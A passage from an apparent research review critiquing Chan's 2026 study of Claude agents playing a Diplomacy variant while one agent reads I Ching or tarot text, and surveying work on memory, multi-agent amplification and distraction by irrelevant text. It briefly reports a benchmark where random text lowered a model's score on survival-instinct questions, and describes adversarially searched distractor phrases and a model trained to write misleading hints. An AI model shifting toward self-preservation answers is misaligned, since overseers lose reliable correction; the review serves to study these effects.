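The probe's null result is informative only if the probe could have detected effects as large as those in the games. Suppose each run is a single choice between holding and moving at even odds, and a text has the same effect in every position. With 320 runs per text, the difference between two texts then has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The probe would almost certainly have detected a gap of 17 points, the amount by which tarot's hold rate exceeded the control's in the games. It would have had only a somewhat better than even chance of detecting the I Ching's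 9-point gap. Tarot's higher hold rate in the games therefore probably didn't come from the cards making each separate decision more cautious. The evidence against such an effect is weaker for the I Ching.

The second measure is how much complete sets of orders differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). On this measure, tarot exceeded the noise floor by about twice as much as the I Ching did.

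| Comparison | Average difference | Excess over the floor | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control with control | 0.294 | | |
| I Ching with control | 0.329 | 0.035 | 0.60 |
| Tarot with control | 0.368 | 0.074 | 0.021 |

The tarot result is the only sign in the probe that an oracle changed Han's orders, and the effect is small. With two armies, the difference between a pair of runs is 0 if their orders are identical and 0.67 if they share only one order. An excess of 0.074 is therefore equivalent to about one pair in nine going from identical orders to one shared order. The result remains significant, but only narrowly, after a correction for testing two oracles doubles the p-value to 0.042. Since hold rates didn't change, tarot seems to have affected which moves Han made rather than how often it moved.

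This measure can miss an effect when its only baseline is how often control runs disagree with each other. Suppose that under the control text Han attacks Wei half the time and Qin half the time, so half of all pairs of control runs disagree. Now suppose a reading makes Han attack Wei every time. A run with the reading and a control run still disagree half the time, so the comparison shows no effect. Measuring how often runs with the reading disagree with each other would reveal the change, because they never would. The I Ching result therefore doesn't prove that Han's choices were the same with and without a hexagram.

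Han wrote about a third more reasoning with either oracle than with the control. This is the most consistent effect in the probe, though the mandate to answer explicitly could explain it.

### Differences between the texts

The control is a poor stand-in for an agent left to itself because its tactical questions act as a scaffold for strategy, as Chan concedes in the June 2026 version of the paper. So the higher hold rates with oracle text could mean that the control made Han more active, while the oracles had very little effect.

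Wording can have effects of that size. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets ordinary LLMs play standard Diplomacy, and found that the models wasted many turns holding. They rewrote the instructions three times and measured the hold rate of Mistral-Small (24 billion parameters), which started at 58.9%. Telling the model to support its own attacks first and its allies' moves second lowered the rate to 45.8%. Stressing that nearly every hold wastes a turn lowered it to 40.8%, and a very aggressive version that called the units "conquistadors" lowered it to 24.1%.

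These instructions were much blunter than Chan's control, and Duffy and colleagues found that smaller models responded especially strongly to such changes, so Claude Opus 4.6 might have reacted less. But even their mildest rewrite lowered holding by 13 points, more than the 9-point gap between Chan's control and the I Ching. An experiment on oracle text would need a control text without strategic content, and preferably a condition with no added text.

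The prompts also differ in length. Chan describes the control as length-matched but lists the lack of a length control among the limitations. The paper's sample prompts suggest that length was not controlled, since the control sample is about 50 words long and the I Ching sample about 115. The questions also differ: the control's are about threats and territory, the I Ching mandate's about what the hexagram illuminates, and the tarot mandate's about each card's position in the spread. Any of these differences could change how an agent thinks about its turn.

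The scrambled text doesn't isolate the effect of meaning either, because Han could still read each hexagram's name and, in many cases, an intact Chinese judgment. Hold rates were similar for intact and scrambled text, which shows that coherent English commentary made little difference, but the advice may still have influenced Han's decisions.

The uneven texts also make it hard to say why tarot changed Han's orders in the probe while the I Ching apparently didn't. The probe doesn't establish that the two oracles differ from each other. Their scores are 0.039 apart, roughly the same as the gap between the I Ching and the floor, which was well within chance. Chan suggests that a model trained mainly on Western text might respond more to a Western oracle, but if the difference is real, the tarot labels are a simpler explanation. A card marked "retreat" gives an agent something definite to react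 to, whereas a hexagram about conflict has to be interpreted. Unfamiliarity with the I Ching probably isn't the cause, because the model could supply a hexagram's content from its number.

Chan proposes testing the cultural idea by crossing the two oracles with Chinese and Western models, each reasoning in Chinese and in English. If culture matters, a Chinese model reasoning in Chinese should respond more to the I Ching than to tarot. Chan argues that neither the format of the texts nor the models' exposure to them in training could produce this reversal. That seems right about format, which would be the same for every model, but exposure alone might produce the reversal, because a Chinese model was probably trained on far more text about the I Ching than about tarot.

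### What the second version withdrew

The first version of Chan's paper, from May 2026, covered 41 games and claimed that symbolic prompts change how risk-averse an agent is. It already reported that neither hexagrams nor cards predicted Han's actions. Chan concluded that if the content of a reading made no difference, the act of interpreting it must have disrupted the model's habits. In this account, the I Ching opened up unusual moves because its abstract language took effort to apply, and tarot made Han more defensive over 20 rounds because so many of its cards have cautious meanings.

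The argument didn't rule out that the conditions could have differed because the four campaigns diverged, without any of the texts changing how Han made a given decision. The memory-free probe directly tested whether interpretation changes decisions, and its results appear in the second version, from June 2026. There Chan writes that the probe doesn't support the earlier reading, and instead attributes the differences between conditions to accumulated memory and the interaction of seven agents.

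The probe is a better test of the I Ching explanation than of the tarot one. Chan's account of the I Ching predicts a change whenever Han interprets a hexagram, so that change should show up in a single call. A gradual effect of gloomy cards would need many rounds to build up, so a test without memory can't detect it. The second version keeps both explanations but labels them as untested hypotheses.

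Chan also revised the description of the scrambled text. In the first version, Chan called that condition "theoretically decisive" and printed a sample in which the judgment was garbled English. In the second, Chan printed a sample closer to what Han received, with the Chinese judgment intact, and wrote that the condition limits the possible role of content but does not eliminate it. In both versions, Chan calls the study an observation and not a definitive causal claim.

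In one passage, the second version still says that tarot makes the model excessively risk-averse and that the I Ching counteracts its natural caution. This conflicts with the probe, which found no reliable change in hold rates under either oracle. The I Ching claim is also hard to reconcile with the games, in which Han held more often with a hexagram than with the control.

Chan (2026) also checked results against repeated runs in *Statistical Properties of the King Wen Sequence*, which tested whether the traditional order of the I Ching's hexagrams could improve the training of a small language model. In one experiment, Chan varied the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step, according to patterns taken from different sequences. The traditional order made the model worse. Two comparison patterns seemed to improve it, but when Chan trained the unmodified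 model 30 times with different random seeds, its results varied by more than either improvement.

Chan ranks replication on other companies' models first among the checks for the Warring States experiment. All seven players were copies of Claude Opus 4.6, so the "turtle" habit and the apparent lack of response to hexagrams may both be specific to that model.

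## How one agent's oracle might affect a whole game

Han never won a game in the Warring States experiment, but the winners varied with the text that Han read. Yan won most of the control games, Qin won half of the tarot games, and Qi won half of the games with scrambled text. Chan attributes this to a chain of effects:

1. The oracle slightly changes how Han reasons or what it orders.
2. Memory carries the change into later rounds and later games.
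3. The six rival states, which never see the oracle, respond to Han's behaviour.
4. These responses build up over a campaign until a different state wins.

In the memory-free probe, tarot changed Han's orders only slightly and the I Ching had no detectable effect. To change who wins the game, memory and the rivals' responses would have to amplify a tiny initial difference, and Chan doesn't claim to know which of the two contributes more.

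### The winners

If no state controls 14 supply centres after 20 rounds, the state with the most centres wins. The 41 games in the four main conditions ended as follows:

| Han's text | Yan | Chu | Qin | Qi | Zhao | Wei | Draw | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| I Ching | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Tarot | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
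| Scrambled | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

To check whether the rows differ by more than chance, Chan shuffled the condition labels across the 41 games 100,000 times. About 130 of the shuffles produced a table as uneven as the real one, which gives $p \approx 0.001$.

The evidence for differences between individual conditions is much weaker. The winners under scrambled text differ from those under the control ($p = 0.016$) and the I Ching ($p = 0.029$), but neither difference meets the threshold of 0.008 required by a Bonferroni correction for the six possible pairs. The winners don't differ significantly among the control, I Ching and tarot conditions, where every pairwise p-value is above 0.11.

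Qin won none of its I Ching games, a result Chan emphasizes, but it won only one of the 11 control games, so the I Ching had little room to lower its win rate. Qin's unusual condition is tarot, where it won five games. The evidence for a difference is strong when tarot is compared with the other three conditions combined, where Qin won 2 of 31 games ($p = 0.006$), but weaker when it is compared with the control alone ($p = 0.064$). Combining the other conditions assumes that they are interchangeable, and the overall test suggests they aren't. Qi's five wins with scrambled text are significant against both the other conditions combined ($p = 0.006$) and the control alone ($p = 0.012$).

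Oddly, the least coherent oracle has the clearest association with a winner. Chan takes this to mean that even a broken oracle changes the game in its own way. It could also mean that each campaign develops its own favourite, regardless of what Han reads.

### What the agents remember

After each game, all seven agents review a summary and write lessons for themselves. Each lesson describes a situation, gives advice for it, and has a confidence rating. In later games, before an agent gives orders, the software adds up to eight of that agent's lessons to its context. The software chooses them by a score with fixed weights of 0.5 for similarity to the current situation, 0.3 for recency and 0.2 for confidence, and takes at most two from any one game. An agent therefore sees no lessons in the first game of a campaign, at most two in the second, and can't see eight until the fifth. Agents never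 see each other's lessons, and every new campaign starts with none.

In the I Ching campaign, Han's lessons kept the oracle's language. Han once randomly drew hexagram 14, Great Possession, at the start of a game in which it failed to gain territory. It later recorded, with high confidence, the lesson that "Great Possession requires building alliances before the first move." The software could show Han this lesson in any later game.

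This shows that traces of a draw can survive from game to game, but not that they change Han's orders, because Chan's probe removed all memories, not only these. The memory system also preserves much more than traces of the oracle. Six of the seven agents never read a hexagram or card, and their lessons record other events, such as an attack that succeeded or an ally that broke a promise.

### Separating the hexagrams from the reflection

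Han reads a new hexagram every round, and after each game it uses the I Ching to reflect on what happened, which shapes the lessons it saves. Chan ran two further campaigns of ten games to separate the effects of these two uses. In one, Han read hexagrams but reflected in ordinary terms. In the other, Han received the control text each round and used the I Ching only for reflection.

The most striking difference was in stalemates, which the software declares when no supply centre changes hands for three rounds in a row. (A stalemate can still have a winner if one state is ahead.)

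| | Ordinary reflection | I Ching reflection |
|---|---|---|
| **Control text each round** | 0 of 11 | 6 of 10 |
| **Hexagram each round** | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Frozen boards occurred with either component alone but never with both together. The stalemates also shortened the average game to about 15 rounds in each of the two new campaigns, compared with almost 20 in the control and full I Ching campaigns. Chan calls this the strongest result in the dataset.

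Chan suggests that hexagrams alone make Han erratic, so its neighbours turn defensive and the game ends in stalemate. I Ching reflection alone supposedly produces lessons that Han can't use without hexagrams, so it plays much like the control agent. With both, in Chan's account, the lessons turn the disruption into a coherent strategy. This explanation doesn't account for the six reflection-only games that ended in stalemate. None of the control games did, so if Han played much like the control agent, stalemates should have been rare.

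The case for an effect of hexagrams alone rests on Fisher's exact test, which compares 5 stalemates in 10 games with 0 in 11. There are five stalemates among 21 games. If hexagrams made no difference, any five of the 21 games would be equally likely to be the ones that froze. There are 20,349 ways to choose five games from 21, and in 252 of them all five come from the hexagram campaign:

$$p = \frac{\binom{10}{5}}{\binom{21}{5}} = \frac{252}{20{,}349} \approx 0.012$$

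Qi's record with scrambled text gives the same p-value because it has the same numbers, five wins in 10 games against none in 11.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that games sharing a memory are independent. If the lessons from a frozen game favour holding, the next game is more likely to freeze too, and the chance of finding all five stalemates in the same campaign would be much higher than 0.012.

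### One campaign per condition

Each condition had only one campaign, so the effect of Han's text can't be separated from that campaign's history, and the p-values are very different when whole campaigns are the unit of analysis. The overall test on winners shuffled individual games between conditions. Shuffling whole campaigns only reorders the rows of the winners table, which stays just as uneven, so every shuffle matches the real result and $p = 1$.

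Chan measured how far the effect of hexagrams on stalemates depends on the type of reflection. With hexagrams, the stalemate rate rose by 50 percentage points under ordinary reflection and fell by 60 under I Ching reflection, a difference of 110 points. Shuffling individual games gave $p \approx 0.00005$. Shuffling whole campaigns allows only six ways to choose which two of the four go in the control and full I Ching cells, and two of the six give a difference at least that large in either direction. The p-value is therefore 1/3, the lowest possible with four campaigns, so they provide almost no statistical evidence about whether the oracle had an effect.

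Campaigns could easily produce such a pattern even if Han's text had no effect. Suppose each campaign randomly settles on one of the six rivals, which then wins about half the games. Four campaigns would have at least three different favourites 83% of the time, and a researcher could easily attribute each favourite to a different oracle.

The I Ching campaign had no consistent winner. Yan won four of the first six games and none of the last four. The change coincided with the fix for the configuration error that had left Han with only hexagram numbers, so the fuller text could have caused it. Chan also mentions growing memory and small-sample noise as possible causes.

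The changes in the tarot result are also consistent with campaigns affecting outcomes. The p-value for Qin's advantage was 0.007 after six tarot games, 0.091 after ten games from scattered campaigns, and 0.006 when Chan used ten games from a single campaign. In the control, Yan's wins similarly rose from four of 11 to seven when Chan replaced four games from mixed campaigns with reruns in one continuous campaign.

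Chan interprets the results as showing that continuous memory strengthens each condition's tendencies, which resetting memory had hidden. But continuous memory would also make a campaign repeat its own early results even if the text had no effect. New campaigns could help distinguish these explanations. Qin should do well in most tarot campaigns if tarot favours it, whereas different states should dominate different tarot campaigns if each campaign merely repeats its early results. The scattered games were better evidence on this question, and the result was weaker in them.

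### The search for a mechanism

Chan first attributed Qin's poor results in the I Ching campaign to cooperation by Han. Late in those games, 17% of Han's orders supported other states' armies, compared with 7.5% in the control and none with tarot. Chan suggested that this support acted as a "speed bump" for Qin.

The game logs contradicted this. The 17% amounted to only 0.7 orders per game, too few to hold back the strongest expansionist on the board. Qin also won no games in the campaign with I Ching reflection alone, although Han gave no late support to other states there. Han didn't negotiate differently either. In every condition, roughly three-quarters or more of its messages proposed peace or an alliance, and it almost always kept its promises of peace.

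Chan then traced Qin's losses to Chu, whose capital is one move from Three Gorges, a territory that borders two of Qin's three home centres. Chu invaded Qin's home by that route in all ten games of the I Ching campaign that Chan examined, at a median of round 4.5, and in eight of 11 control games, at a median of round 9.5. Chu's instructions were the same in every condition, so although Han's hexagrams seemed to have led to Qin's defeat, nothing explained why Chu would attack earlier when Han was reading the I Ching.

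A follow-up experiment found no effect of Han's text that needed explaining. In two separate I Ching campaigns, Chu invaded more often as the campaign went on (rank correlations of 0.68 and 0.87 between a game's position and whether Chu invaded). Chan also compared early games, and Chu invaded in four of the first ten games of an I Ching campaign and five of the first ten of a control campaign. In a regression that included both the game's position and Han's text, position predicted invasion ($p = 0.006$) and the text did not ($p = 0.55$). The original ten invasions in ten games came from a campaign with a lot of accumulated memory.

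With only ten games on each side, the comparison could have missed a large effect of the text. Even if the games were independent, the results would be compatible with the I Ching raising the invasion rate by 30 percentage points or lowering it by 50. The regression also treats games in the same campaign as independent, so its p-value of 0.006 probably overstates the evidence that a game's position in the campaign matters. Still, the repeated trend is good reason to think that memory changes how the rivals play, since every game starts from the same board and the agents' lessons are what changes between games.

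Chu's invasion rate ranged from 40% to 100% across four campaigns in which Han used the I Ching. The amount of memory the agents had accumulated may explain some of this variation, but the oracle can't explain any of it, because it was the same in all four. The biggest differences between conditions in the winners table, such as Qin's 50% with tarot and 0% with the I Ching, are no larger than this range.

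There is little direct evidence that the oracle affects the rivals through Han. The rivals wrote more reasoning in the scrambled campaign (197 characters per order, compared with 146 in the control), but they supported other armies at similar rates in all four main campaigns. Chan's explanations of how tarot helped Qin and scrambled text helped Qi have not been tested.

### Memory and repeated play in other experiments

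The general idea that memory can change how a group of agents behaves has much better support. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied social dilemmas, games in which each player can gain by acting selfishly but all do better if everyone cooperates. Two or three copies of a model played up to 500 rounds, and the experimenters varied how many past rounds the agents could read, from none to 80.

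They tested seven models in four games, for a total of 28 settings. In 18 of them, cooperation declined as the visible history grew. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, cooperated in 92% of rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma when it could read two past rounds, but only 21% when it could read 80. In the other ten settings, cooperation stayed at 95% or more. Whether cooperation declined depended on the game as well as the model. The larger GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma once it could read any history, but in a game about contributing to a shared fund, its cooperation fell from 75% with two rounds of history to 4% with 80. It is therefore hard to predict how strongly memory affects Claude Opus 4.6, which wasn't tested.

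A longer history also means a longer prompt, so Liu and colleagues tested the two separately. In a game about trust, they kept 80 rounds in the context but replaced all but the latest two with invented records of cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models, so the agents were responding to the history's content and not only to its length. This supports the step in Chan's argument where memory carries a difference, if there is one, into later rounds.

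Liu and colleagues also mixed agents with different memories. In groups of three, replacing agents that could read two rounds with agents that could read 80 reduced the group's total payoff, and the remaining short-memory agents also did worse. So altering one agent's context can harm agents whose prompts haven't changed. But adding 78 rounds of history changes a prompt far more than adding a hexagram does, and the experiment doesn't show that such a small change would affect other agents.

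Repeated runs of the same setting sometimes ended very differently. With 40 rounds of history, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34% cooperation in the Traveler's Dilemma (a game about how much to claim), with a standard deviation of 47 points across three runs. This is consistent with one run of nearly complete cooperation and two of almost none. With two rounds of history, it averaged 93% with a standard deviation of 8. Variation didn't grow with memory in every setting, and three runs are too few to measure it well, but divergence like this would make results from a single run misleading.

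Chan cites this work as evidence that accumulated history matters more than what an agent is told each round, but the experiments don't support that ranking. They compare the content of memory with its length and don't compare memory with instructions. Even with 80 rounds of history, instructing Llama-3.3-70B to give only its decision, rather than reason first, raised its cooperation in one game from 7% to 100%.

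The histories in these experiments are also records of moves in a continuing game, while Chan's agents carry written lessons into new games. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a setup closer to Chan's. Agents went through a series of increasingly complex games before playing one about contributing to a shared fund, and the preparation reduced their payoffs by 27.4%. The paper attributes this partly to "learned pessimism" from earlier games that reward selfish play.

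The order of past results also matters. In *When Machines Meet Each Other* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), 50 agents based on GPT-5 repeatedly predicted how many of them would take part in an activity at a given price. Their predictions moved closer together when the history showed a steady upward or downward trend, and further apart when it was irregular. *How AI Agents Follow the Herd of AI?* (Liu, Dou and Li, 2025) reports that a randomly ordered history prevented convergence. Two campaigns could therefore diverge partly because the same kinds of results arrived in a different order.

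The effect of memory can vary from model to model, as Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) also conclude in *How memory can affect cooperation in an LLM-Based Social Particle Swarm*. A replication of Chan's experiment on another company's model could fail because that model uses its memories differently, even if Chan is right about Claude.

### From a small change to a different outcome

Chan's argument also depends on interaction between agents magnifying small changes. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, tested this with committees of five agents that debated a policy choice for 20 rounds. They ran the committees on a system with no randomness, so exact reruns gave identical results. When they rephrased or reformatted the problem description without changing its meaning, the debates diverged, and the committee often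 made a different final recommendation. The agents were often less sensitive to these changes when they judged the problem once, without a debate.

Memory contributed to the drift. When Shimao and colleagues cut the number of earlier arguments available to agents from 15 to 3 in committees that used commercial models, the debates diverged more slowly in all four scenarios. The study is the closest independent parallel to Chan's chain of effects, because a trivial change in text grows through memory and interaction until it changes the outcome. But every committee member debated the altered problem, while only Han reads the oracle.

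Interaction between agents can magnify the effect of a change in context, but it doesn't always. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same strategic persona in either a plain or a more descriptive format, then had them play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Against opponents that followed fixed rules, the format changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 27 percentage points. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, it changed the rate by 75 points. The effect was also larger when Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash played copies of themselves, but it was about 9 points smaller when DeepSeek-V3.2 did.

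These experiments make it plausible that a tarot card could change who wins a particular campaign, but they give no reason to think that tarot favours Qin. A game that magnifies the effect of one card will also magnify chance differences in the models' wording, so two campaigns with the same oracle could easily have different winners. Greater sensitivity therefore makes it harder to establish that the oracle favours any particular outcome, even though it makes the oracle more likely to change one.

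Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, measured how far identical groups can diverge. Agents read the lyrics of newly generated songs and decided, one after another, which to recommend. In some "worlds" they could see how many recommendations each song already had. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran eight such worlds of 720 agents with the songs listed by popularity and eight with them in random order. In all of these worlds, the songs began with zero recommendations.

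Each song's share of the recommendations varied much more between these worlds than between random halves of a population that couldn't see the counts. When the songs were listed by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted the later results better than the songs' appeal to agents judging alone did, in all 13 models. Early differences also tended to persist. In a similar experiment with people, popularity moved closer to the songs' underlying appeal over time in 15 of 16 worlds, but this didn't happen consistently with the models.

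If an experimenter ran one of these worlds with a tarot card in the prompt and another without, the hit songs would probably differ, and the experimenter could wrongly attribute the difference to the card. More capable models were less susceptible, and when the songs were listed by popularity, Claude Sonnet 4.6's worlds varied slightly less than people's. Claude Opus 4.6 might also be steadier than most of the models in the experiment, but seven rivals fighting over territory have many more ways to influence each other than agents who see only a list of counts.

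Hashemi and colleagues could measure this variation because they ran eight worlds under each condition. Ye and colleagues ran 30 games per condition and treated each game as one observation. A comparable version of Chan's experiment might have eight campaigns with tarot and eight with a neutral text. With ten games per campaign, that would take 160 games, but a permutation test on the 16 campaigns could then give a p-value as low as 0.0002.

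Smaller experiments could test individual steps. Chan proposes removing Han's lessons while keeping the oracle, closing the Three Gorges route, and playing single games without lessons from earlier ones. Researchers could also give fresh agents the lessons from the tarot campaign and have them play without cards. If Qin still won, the lessons alone would be enough to keep it winning, but finding out whether the cards had produced those lessons would require more tarot campaigns.

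## Distraction by irrelevant text and its mechanism

Distraction is a loss of accuracy, caused by irrelevant text, on a task with a right answer. It is easier to demonstrate than a change in Han's play because an experimenter can count the errors. Researchers have found since 2023 that irrelevant text can change a model's answers. More recently, they have traced part of the effect to a general tendency of language models to repeat words from the context.

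### Errors and other changes

Irrelevant text can change a model's choice without causing a mistake. If a tarot card makes Han attack Wei instead of Qin, an experimenter can't mark either attack as correct and can report only that the orders changed. An arithmetic problem has a correct answer, so the experimenter can also identify errors, such as a model putting the cost of a year's soap at $96 when it is $48.

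A drop in accuracy does imply a shift, however. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80% when a text $z$ replaces a control text $c$, at least 10% of the probability must have moved from the right answer to wrong ones. In the notation used earlier for the presence effect:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|P(a \mid s, c) - P(a \mid s, z)\big| \;\ge\; \big|P(\text{right} \mid s, c) - P(\text{right} \mid s, z)\big|$$

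Irrelevant text can change a model's answers without changing its accuracy. The model may swap one wrong answer for another, or fail some problems it would have solved and solve equally many it would have failed. Distraction experiments can therefore show that irrelevant text affects a model, but they understate how much.

Unlike tarot cards, most distractors also don't meet the chance condition for random symbolic text, because experimenters usually write or search for them to cause errors.

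### One extra sentence in an arithmetic problem

Maria uses a bar of soap every two months and pays $8 a bar. A year's supply is 12 ÷ 2 = 6 bars, which costs $48. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added a sentence about Maria's neighbour, who buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. The sentence has no bearing on the soap, but Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, then got the problem wrong under three different prompting methods:

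- When it reasoned step by step, it multiplied $8 by 12 months and answered $96.
- When it split the problem into smaller questions, it assumed that Maria buys soap every 10 months, worked out a cost of $80, multiplied that by 12 and answered $960.
- When it wrote a program, it multiplied 2 by 12 to get 24 bars and answered $192.

Only the $960 answer uses the number from the extra sentence. In the other two cases, the sentence apparently disrupted the calculation without supplying anything to it.

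Shi and colleagues built GSM-IC, a test of distraction by irrelevant text, from 100 grade-school maths problems. They generated 58,052 variants, each with one irrelevant sentence added, and used 4,000 of them. With step-by-step reasoning, Codex solved 95% of the original problems and 72% of the variants. It solved every tested variant for only 6% of the problems. The 6% figure overstates the model's fragility because each problem had about 40 tested variants. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each variant would solve all 40 for only 13% of problems.

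The fall from 95% to 72% is probably somewhat inflated too. Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved. With the same prompt, Codex solved only 60% of a larger set from the same source. Some of its successes on the chosen problems were probably lucky, and any rewording would have turned a few of them into failures.

Every variant contains an extra sentence, so comparing different kinds of extra sentence avoids this difficulty. Codex solved 81% of the variants when the sentence was on another subject, such as somebody's shoe size, and 63% when it was on the problem's subject. The size of the number in the sentence mattered less than its subject. A tarot card in a refund case is more like the shoe size, so these results suggest that it would do less harm than a stray detail from another customer's refund.

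In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models math problems with added clauses that look relevant but don't affect the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65%.

In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of irrelevant material in word problems. Their program creates a network of quantities, such as the numbers of shops in different places, and picks out the chain of steps that leads to the answer. It then adds 1 to 15 quantities outside that chain and turns everything into a word problem. They tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok-3-Beta from the first half of 2025, on 100 problems per setting.

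On problems that required five steps, Grok-3-Beta got every step right 43% of the time with one distractor and 19% with fifteen. GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. Final-answer accuracy also fell but stayed relatively high. Under one of the scoring rules, a solution fails if it uses an unnecessary quantity, even if the answer is correct. A model that breaks this rule may be doing something similar to Han, which discussed a hexagram and then gave an order that the hexagram hadn't affected.

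Yang and colleagues also report that the error rate grows as a power of the number of distractors, with an exponent for Grok-3-Beta of about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems. The larger exponent can't apply to the step errors above, because an error rate of 57% with one distractor would exceed 200% with fifteen. Distractors could still plausibly do more harm in longer problems, since each step is another chance to use the wrong quantity.

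### Models that reason at length

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which might give them time to notice that a sentence is irrelevant. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that they do well on the old GSM-IC test, even when they reason at length. But on simpler questions built by the same researchers, longer reasoning made some models perform worse.

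Each prompt describes two items, such as a cat and a dog, and ends by asking how many there are. The answer is always 2. One to five distractors, either invented statistics about the items or snippets of Python code, appear between the description and the question. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was nearly perfect when it answered without extended reasoning. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with the statistics and to about 80% with the code. OpenAI's o3 was steadier with the statistics, and its accuracy with the code improved when the experimenters asked it to reason for longer.

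In the most dramatic result, DeepSeek R1 with five statistical distractors was right about 70% of the time in its shortest responses and 30% in its longest. Gema and colleagues let the model decide how long to reason, sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length. Confusion may therefore have caused both the long responses and the errors. When the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves, R1's accuracy didn't fall. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell under both procedures, so the evidence that longer reasoning itself lowers accuracy is much stronger for Claude than for R1.

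The transcripts suggest that this happens because the models try to use everything in the prompt. They sometimes considered the simple answer but then returned to the distractors. Using every detail is often sensible, since people seldom include details for no reason. But the same habit could lead an agent to look for a use for a card that is irrelevant to its decision.

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, tested text that is much closer to a card. They used GPT-4o to search for phrases that made DeepSeek V3 fail at maths, then attached three of them to 225 problems and gave the problems to DeepSeek R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. The phrases were advice about saving money, the "interesting fact" that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question asking whether the answer could be around some number, such as 175.

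According to the paper's abstract, the fact about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but the paper's results for the separate phrases don't support this. The cat fact was the only phrase with no advice or number. It didn't measurably change the error rate of R1, the stronger model, and it multiplied the smaller model's by 1.24. The savings advice multiplied R1's errors by 1.7, and the suggested number multiplied them by 2.0.

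Rajeev and colleagues also report that the phrases together triple R1's errors, from 1.5% to 4.5%. This counts a problem as a failure if any of the three phrases produced a wrong answer, which gives the model three chances to fail. If 1.5% is the error rate for a single attempt and errors are independent, three attempts with no added phrase would include an error

$$1 - 0.985^3 \approx 4.4\%$$

of the time. The same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.2%, and the reported figure is 8.0%. Chance alone could therefore account for both combined results.

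The phrases also seemed to lengthen answers. In 28% of cases, R1's response was more than 1.5 times as long as its response to the original problem. But reasoning models' responses vary a lot in length from run to run, so this figure means little without a comparison between repeated runs of the unchanged problem.

### Random documents in an agent's context

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test of distraction, includes distractors drawn at random. The researchers ran seven models on eleven existing benchmarks covering questions about retrieved documents, reasoning, social bias, models' views of themselves, and customer service with software tools. Each of the 2,766 problems came in four versions: one with no added text, one with a random document, one with a random conversation between a user and a chatbot, and one with a passage that another model had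 written to resemble the problem without helping to solve it. The researchers removed cases in which the added text might have helped.

Lee and colleagues average the eleven scores with the harmonic mean, which the lowest scores dominate. Their headline drop of 80% comes from an 8-billion-parameter model that scored under 1% on one test, and in an ordinary average the same model's drop is 45%. Ordinary averages for the three largest models with published sizes or top scores in the study are:

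| Model | No added text | Random document | Random conversation | Passage resembling the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 74% | 67% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76% | 64% | 66% | 57% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75% | 66% | 61% | 60% |

All three models, which date from 2025, lost 6 to 12 percentage points of accuracy when they read a random document. The experiment had no control with neutral text of the same length, so some of the loss may come from the longer prompt rather than the document's content.

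The damage to tool use varied with the model and the kind of irrelevant text. With a random document in the context, DeepSeek R1's success at retail customer service fell from 64% to 36%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell only from 75% to 70%. A random conversation lowered Gemini's success to 40%. This may be because the conversation contains another user's requests, which are easier for an agent to mistake for part of its own job than an encyclopedia article is.

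Two of the eleven tests, on self-awareness and the instinct to survive, score replies against the answers the designers prefer, which are not right or wrong in the ordinary sense. With a random document in context, gpt-oss-120b's score on the survival questions fell from 85% to 50%, while DeepSeek R1's stayed at 100%. The drop suggests that unrelated text can change what a model chooses as well as how often it makes mistakes.

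In Lee and colleagues' results table, a random document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a test of social bias from 94% to 90%, while passages written to resemble the problems lowered it to 60.5%. Lee and colleagues argue that random text can make models misaligned, but they cite the fall to 60.5%, which the random document did not cause.

They also gave models tools, such as a document search and a calculator, and let them work in several steps. These agents did better than the same models without tools on the clean problems, but worse when any of the three kinds of text was added. The researchers suggest that agents rely too heavily on what their tools return and carry mistakes from one step into the next. Both explanations fit the way an agent's context accumulates, but the experiment didn't test them separately.

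There is less evidence about newer models. *Seirênes* (2026) describes a model trained to write hints that mislead another model on maths problems. The hints also lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, which came out in late 2025. But a typical hint begins with a valid step and then introduces a logical error. This is misleading advice about the task itself, so the result shows little about how such models handle a tarot card. None of these experiments covers the leading models of late 2026.

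### How words in the context become more likely

Some of these effects may start with the way a model assigns probabilities to single tokens. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that a model gives a token a higher probability simply because the token appeared earlier in the context. They call this contextual entrainment, and measured it as follows:

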